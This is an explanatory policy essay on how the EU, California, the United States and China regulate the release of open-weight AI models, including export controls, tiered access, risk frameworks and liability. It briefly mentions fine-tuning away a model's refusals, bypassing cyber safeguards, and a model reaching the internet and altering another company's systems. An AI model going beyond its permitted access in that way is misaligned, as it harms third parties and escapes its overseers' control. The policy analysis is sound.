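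Independence from suppliers is the benefit that depends most on publishing the weights. GISAID could cut off Nextstrain's data overnight, and a company that hosts an AI model can raise its price, change its behaviour or refuse a customer. It cannot do any of this to someone who has a copy. Because published weights cannot be withdrawn, a dangerous release is hard to correct, but a business or government that relies on the model also has a guarantee that it will still work next year. They will still depend on a small number of developers, many of them Chinese, for a better model.

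## Rules and proposals for releasing open-weight models

The United States, the European Union and China have no general ban on open-weight models. The EU and California require large developers to test or document the models they release, and China has proposed export licences that officials would grant almost automatically to open-source projects. American policy has changed several times, and in July 2026 a reported plan to ban Chinese open models started a dispute involving most of the AI industry.

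### Europe and California

The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts developers of many open models from some of its documentation requirements. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They are exempt if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on using the model under a free and open-source licence. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

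The European Commission, which enforces these rules, interprets "open-source" fairly strictly. Research-only licences do not qualify, and neither do licences that require very large companies to ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licence does. But its guidelines allow proportionate bans on uses that would seriously endanger public safety. A developer can therefore forbid weapons work and keep the exemption, although the Open Source Initiative would reject such a licence.

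The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate other models. The developer must evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor a model once its weights are public, and encourages them to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release.

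The threshold can miss capable models. A common estimate of the computing used in training is six times the number of parameters active for each token, times the number of tokens in the training data. For DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek built R1, this gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

or a third of the EU threshold, although R1 was only about four months behind the best closed models when it came out. The Commission could designate such a model individually, but probably not before its developer had published it.

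California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, which many open-source developers opposed. The new law has no exemption for open models, but it requires less of all developers than the 2024 bill would have.

| | EU AI Act (systemic risk) | California |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ calculations, or designation by the Commission | 10²⁶ calculations; the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
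| Before release | Evaluate the model and reduce serious risks | Publish a report on the model; large developers also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments |
| After release | Report serious incidents | Report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days |
| Power over a dangerous model | The Commission can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it | None |
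| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The Commission's power to recall a model is much less effective once people have copies. Its rules also do little about people who modify a model. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or systemic risk takes on the duties of a developer. The Commission's rough test is whether the change used more than a third as much computing power as the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who publishes a version without safeguards will rarely count as its developer.

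### American policy since 2024

President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study open-weight models. In its July 2024 report, the NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting them at the time, but did not rule out restricting later models. It advised the government to collect evidence on the marginal risk of open models and prepare to act if that risk grew.

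In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required export licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* notes that the rule excluded open-weight models, as well as closed ones trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply, and in July its AI Action Plan encouraged American developers to publish open models.

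The administration took a very different approach to two closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. The reason, according to Lawfare, was a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards, and the order was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that train it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

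The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. The day after the order, for example, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised it as a model that companies in any country could download and run. Customers around the world also learned from the order that they could lose access to an American model overnight.

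### Before and after publication

American export rules do not cover software and technical information that anyone can freely obtain, so they can apply to a model's weights only until the developer publishes them. Until then, sending the weights to a foreigner can count as an export, even if that person works in the same office in California. The Commerce Department can also write to a single company to say that it needs a licence, as it did with Anthropic.

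A hosted model is a harder case, because the weights never leave the company's computers. According to the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends its model a prompt and gets a reply.

Most commentators doubt that export controls can do much about software. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, finds that controls have worked far less well on digital goods than on physical ones, and the long attempt to contain encryption supports this. An article in Just Security argues that controls on open models are likely to be porous, and that how each model is released should depend on its risk. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is a little more hopeful and thinks controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are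 the obvious candidate, because a developer needs thousands of them and they have to be physically shipped.

Requiring American developers to get a licence before publishing weights might also violate their right to free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system. That is sensible and need not be burdensome. The judges in Bernstein's encryption case objected to vague grounds for refusal, a lack of deadlines and a lack of court review, and Congress could write a law that avoids all three.

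### China's draft export rules

Officials in Beijing have also begun to treat AI models as exports. In July 2026, the consultancy Trivium China discussed reports that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.AI) about controls. On 16 October, the ministry's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), these include technologies for models, agents and computing clusters.

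The draft treats open-source releases more gently than other exports. A ministry spokesperson explained the details in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026).

| What a Chinese company does with a restricted AI technology | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| It has already published the technology as open source or in a paper | Outside the controls |
| It publishes the technology as open source for the first time | An export, but with an automatic licence or similar shortcut |
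| It installs a model on a customer's computers abroad | An export that needs a licence |
| It runs a model on its own cloud abroad | An export, which may qualify for an automatic licence |
| It lets foreigners use a model through an app, a website or a programming interface | Not an export of the model |

The last row is almost the reverse of the order to Anthropic, which restricted foreigners' access to a hosted model. The Chinese approach makes more sense as a way of keeping technology at home, because a company can cut off a user's access but can't take back a file. But it is strange to scrutinise installing a model for one foreign customer more closely than releasing it to the whole world. The ministry says it wants to support open-source innovation, which explains the lighter scrutiny of public releases but doesn't make them any less risky.

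The automatic licences could still become important, because companies would have to tell the government what they were about to publish, and officials who now plan to approve almost everything could later approve less. The effect of the rules would also depend on how officials classify each technology. The ministry would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. Developers might not be able to publish general-purpose models that are good at hacking if officials put them in the prohibited category, but little would change if that category covered only specialised tools.

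The public could comment until 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies abroad.

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) explains that Beijing has allowed open releases so far because they bring Chinese companies attention, talent and investment, put Chinese technology into foreign products, and challenge the high prices of American rivals. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this policy, because the government already watches its domestic internet so closely. A major cyberattack or a laboratory demonstration of an AI-assisted pathogen might change it. Officials may also expect American companies to meet any new danger first because their models are ahead, but relying on that is risky when the lead is only a few months.

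Companies sometimes withhold their models' weights without a government order. Alibaba did not publish the weights of the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 series, which Webster attributes mainly to its interest in selling cloud services. It resumed publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8, and now seeks a share of the revenue from other companies that host them.

### The dispute of July 2026

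In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that rivalled the best American ones in general ability. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a crippling cyberattack and preserve the American lead. According to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), some officials also wanted a ban as retaliation for distillation, because they believed that Chinese companies had trained models on the output of American ones.

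On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against such restrictions. Microsoft published the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with a longer list of signatories that included Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Open weights let businesses and universities use advanced AI without training their own model or paying a leading company's prices for every task.
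2. They increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier.
3. They carry real risks, because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace.
4. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability.
5. Closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, and outsiders may not notice. Relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.
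6. Governments should therefore not prohibit open weights, and should tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

The first two points are well supported. The fourth shows that defenders need good models, but not that everyone does, since companies can give vetted defenders early access. The fifth is a good reason to examine closed models more carefully, but it does not make open ones safer.

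The conclusion fits badly with the third point, because a government that waits for a demonstrated harm cannot recall the model that caused it.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on 27 July that also opposed a ban, but for different reasons:

1. Open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.
2. The greatest danger is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States and uses it for conquest or repression. It could do this without publishing any weights.
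3. The second danger is misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models that do not behave as intended. Open weights may increase it, because developers cannot monitor or withdraw them.
4. A ban on use by American businesses would not help with either danger, since bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.
5. Governments should instead keep advanced chips from China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

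Anthropic also disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, it said, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

The fourth point is persuasive about a ban that covers only users, but a ban that also covered American hosts and cloud companies would make a model somewhat harder for criminals to get. The proposal for testing leaves open what should happen to a model that fails, which is the most difficult question. The owner of a closed model could add filters and monitoring, but the developer of an open one might have no remedy except not publishing it. Someone could therefore oppose a ban on the whole category and still support rules that would keep the most capable open models off the market.

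### Who gains from each position

Forlini doubts that either side acted only on principle. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, and could come to depend on those customers as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips. Replit, a programming platform that signed the letter, builds its service on other companies' models and would welcome cheaper ones. OpenAI may worry most about officials deciding which models a company can offer. Several other signatories, including Amazon and Microsoft, rent out servers that run open models.

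Anthropic sells access to closed models, and open models undercut them on price. Limits on chips and distillation would hold back some of its competitors, and compulsory tests would probably burden developers more if they cannot rely on monitoring. However, Anthropic would also have profited from a ban on Chinese models, so its opposition to one is fairly credible. Its commercial interests justify checking each argument carefully but do not justify dismissing it.

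Both sides opposed a ban, accepted that open models have real benefits and cannot be withdrawn once released, and wanted targeted legal measures against unlawful distillation. Both also favoured evaluating models for dangerous abilities, but they disagreed about whether governments should require this and whether openness would help attackers or defenders more.

By mid-August the signatories seemed to have won more than they had asked for. The administration had set up a voluntary programme to review advanced models before release, and according to MacCarthy it apparently left out open-weight models. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a configuration error during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, so that version would presumably have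 escaped the review. It is hard to see why it should get less scrutiny when Meta could no longer correct it after release.

### If a model fails a biology test

Several proposals lie between banning open models and leaving the decision entirely to developers. In a hypothetical case, a company wants to publish a model that would be very useful for designing vaccines. The model refuses dangerous requests, but when testers fine-tune a copy, the copy gives novices substantial help with a known biological threat.

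Under the tiered system in *Beyond the Binary*, the company could not freely publish the weights, but it could let credentialed researchers download them, much as some medical databases admit approved scientists. Others could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Government institutes for AI safety would help set the thresholds for each tier, so that one company could not freely publish what another had judged too dangerous.

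The sandbox is the better choice for this model. One careless or dishonest researcher who downloaded it could make it public, just as leaked copies of Cobalt Strike ended up with criminals. Vaccine designers would lose some freedom to modify the model, and somebody would have to pay for the computers. *Beyond the Binary* accepts that some future models may not be safe to open at any tier.

Staged access changes the timing of a release. Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing dual-use risks. According to Tse and colleagues, the company first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This suits a model that is good at hacking, because the partners can patch flaws before the weights are public. Nobody could develop vaccines against every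 plausible threat in a few months, so for the imagined model, staging would help only if the company were willing to stop before publishing the weights.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* by Tse and colleagues uses three zones. Developers may publish green models with ordinary documentation. Yellow models get a restricted or staged release, and the company suspends the release of red ones. To choose a zone, it considers four things together:

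- where and how people will use the model
- who might misuse it, from ordinary users to groups with resources like a developer's own
- what a capable attacker could make it do after further training
- how well society could withstand the resulting harm.

An open model enters a more dangerous zone at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer cannot rely on monitoring. The hypothetical company would have to judge the fine-tuned copy rather than the original. It would probably put the model in the red zone, or in the yellow zone with vetted access if the model's help stayed below the framework's limits for biological threats.

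This is the most practical of the proposals, since it specifies what a developer should test and what to do with the result. The fourth factor is awkward because a country that screens all synthetic DNA orders could tolerate a more capable model than one that does not, but published weights reach both. The company should therefore assess how well the least protected countries could cope, which would make the framework stricter than it looks. The framework is also voluntary, and each company chooses its own zone. It does not settle who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to do harm.

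If liability followed control, each party would pay for harm it could have prevented. The company controlled the decision to publish and knew about the failed test. Someone who removed the model's refusals and shared the result would be responsible for that version, and a website that ignored warnings would be responsible for keeping it online.

EU law is moving partly in this direction. Under a new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, people can claim compensation for injuries from defective software without proving negligence. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that arise while the product is under its control, for instance through an update. Anyone who substantially modifies the product outside that control is treated as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.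 A volunteer would normally qualify, but lawyers could dispute whether the exemption covers a cloud company that gives away a model to attract customers.

The imagined company might still escape liability by arguing that the attacker caused the harm, and that a model is not defective just because a criminal retrained it. The failed test would be the best evidence against the company, which gives companies a reason not to run such tests unless the law requires them. No company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. Compulsory insurance would help a little, because an insurer has an interest in checking the model before release, but the insurer would also have to limit its coverage. Liability is better suited to more common harms, such as fraud or sexual images of real people, where someone can identify the victim and value the damage.

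### Developers in other countries

One objection to all of these options is that a developer abroad can ignore them. If the imagined company were American and kept its model in a sandbox, a Chinese competitor might publish an equally capable one a few months later. The American company would then have given up its users without preventing much harm.

The AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. A company like Alibaba, which sells cloud services around the world, could lose foreign business if it disobeys. But a small start-up that only gives away weights may have no assets in Europe from which the Commission could collect a fine. Similarly, a victim in Ohio could win a lawsuit in an American court and never collect from a company in Beijing.

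Voluntary schemes can cross borders more easily than laws. Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3 although no foreign law required it to, and it helped write a framework for its competitors. But a company that skips these steps can publish sooner, and the companies that follow them cannot stop it.

MacCarthy would ban models that have failed a safety assessment and enforce the ban through American hosts and cloud companies. Critics usually reply that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy answers that people said the same about guns, but the comparison is weak because guns can't be copied and sent over the internet as weights can. A ban on hosting would still hinder people who need to rent a server with many chips, as most users of the largest models do. It would do little about models that run on a laptop or on servers in countries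 without such a ban.

Cooperation between governments is therefore the most promising answer, at least for biological threats. Amodei and MacCarthy both argue that China has its own reasons to prevent biological attacks. MacCarthy wanted the subject raised in American talks with China that were due to begin in September 2026, and wanted to require every model to pass safety tests before it could be sold in the United States. China's proposed export licences could let Beijing carry out its side of an agreement, if officials were willing to refuse licences.

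The American and Chinese governments could make a difference without a worldwide treaty, because most of the developers who can train a leading model are American or Chinese. They could begin by promising to stop the release of weights that fail an agreed biology test. Each would want proof that the other was keeping the promise, which is difficult when companies can train and test models in secret. But publication is easy to see, and either side could download the other's new models and run the test. The agreement would become harder to maintain as training gets cheaper and more countries produce capable models.
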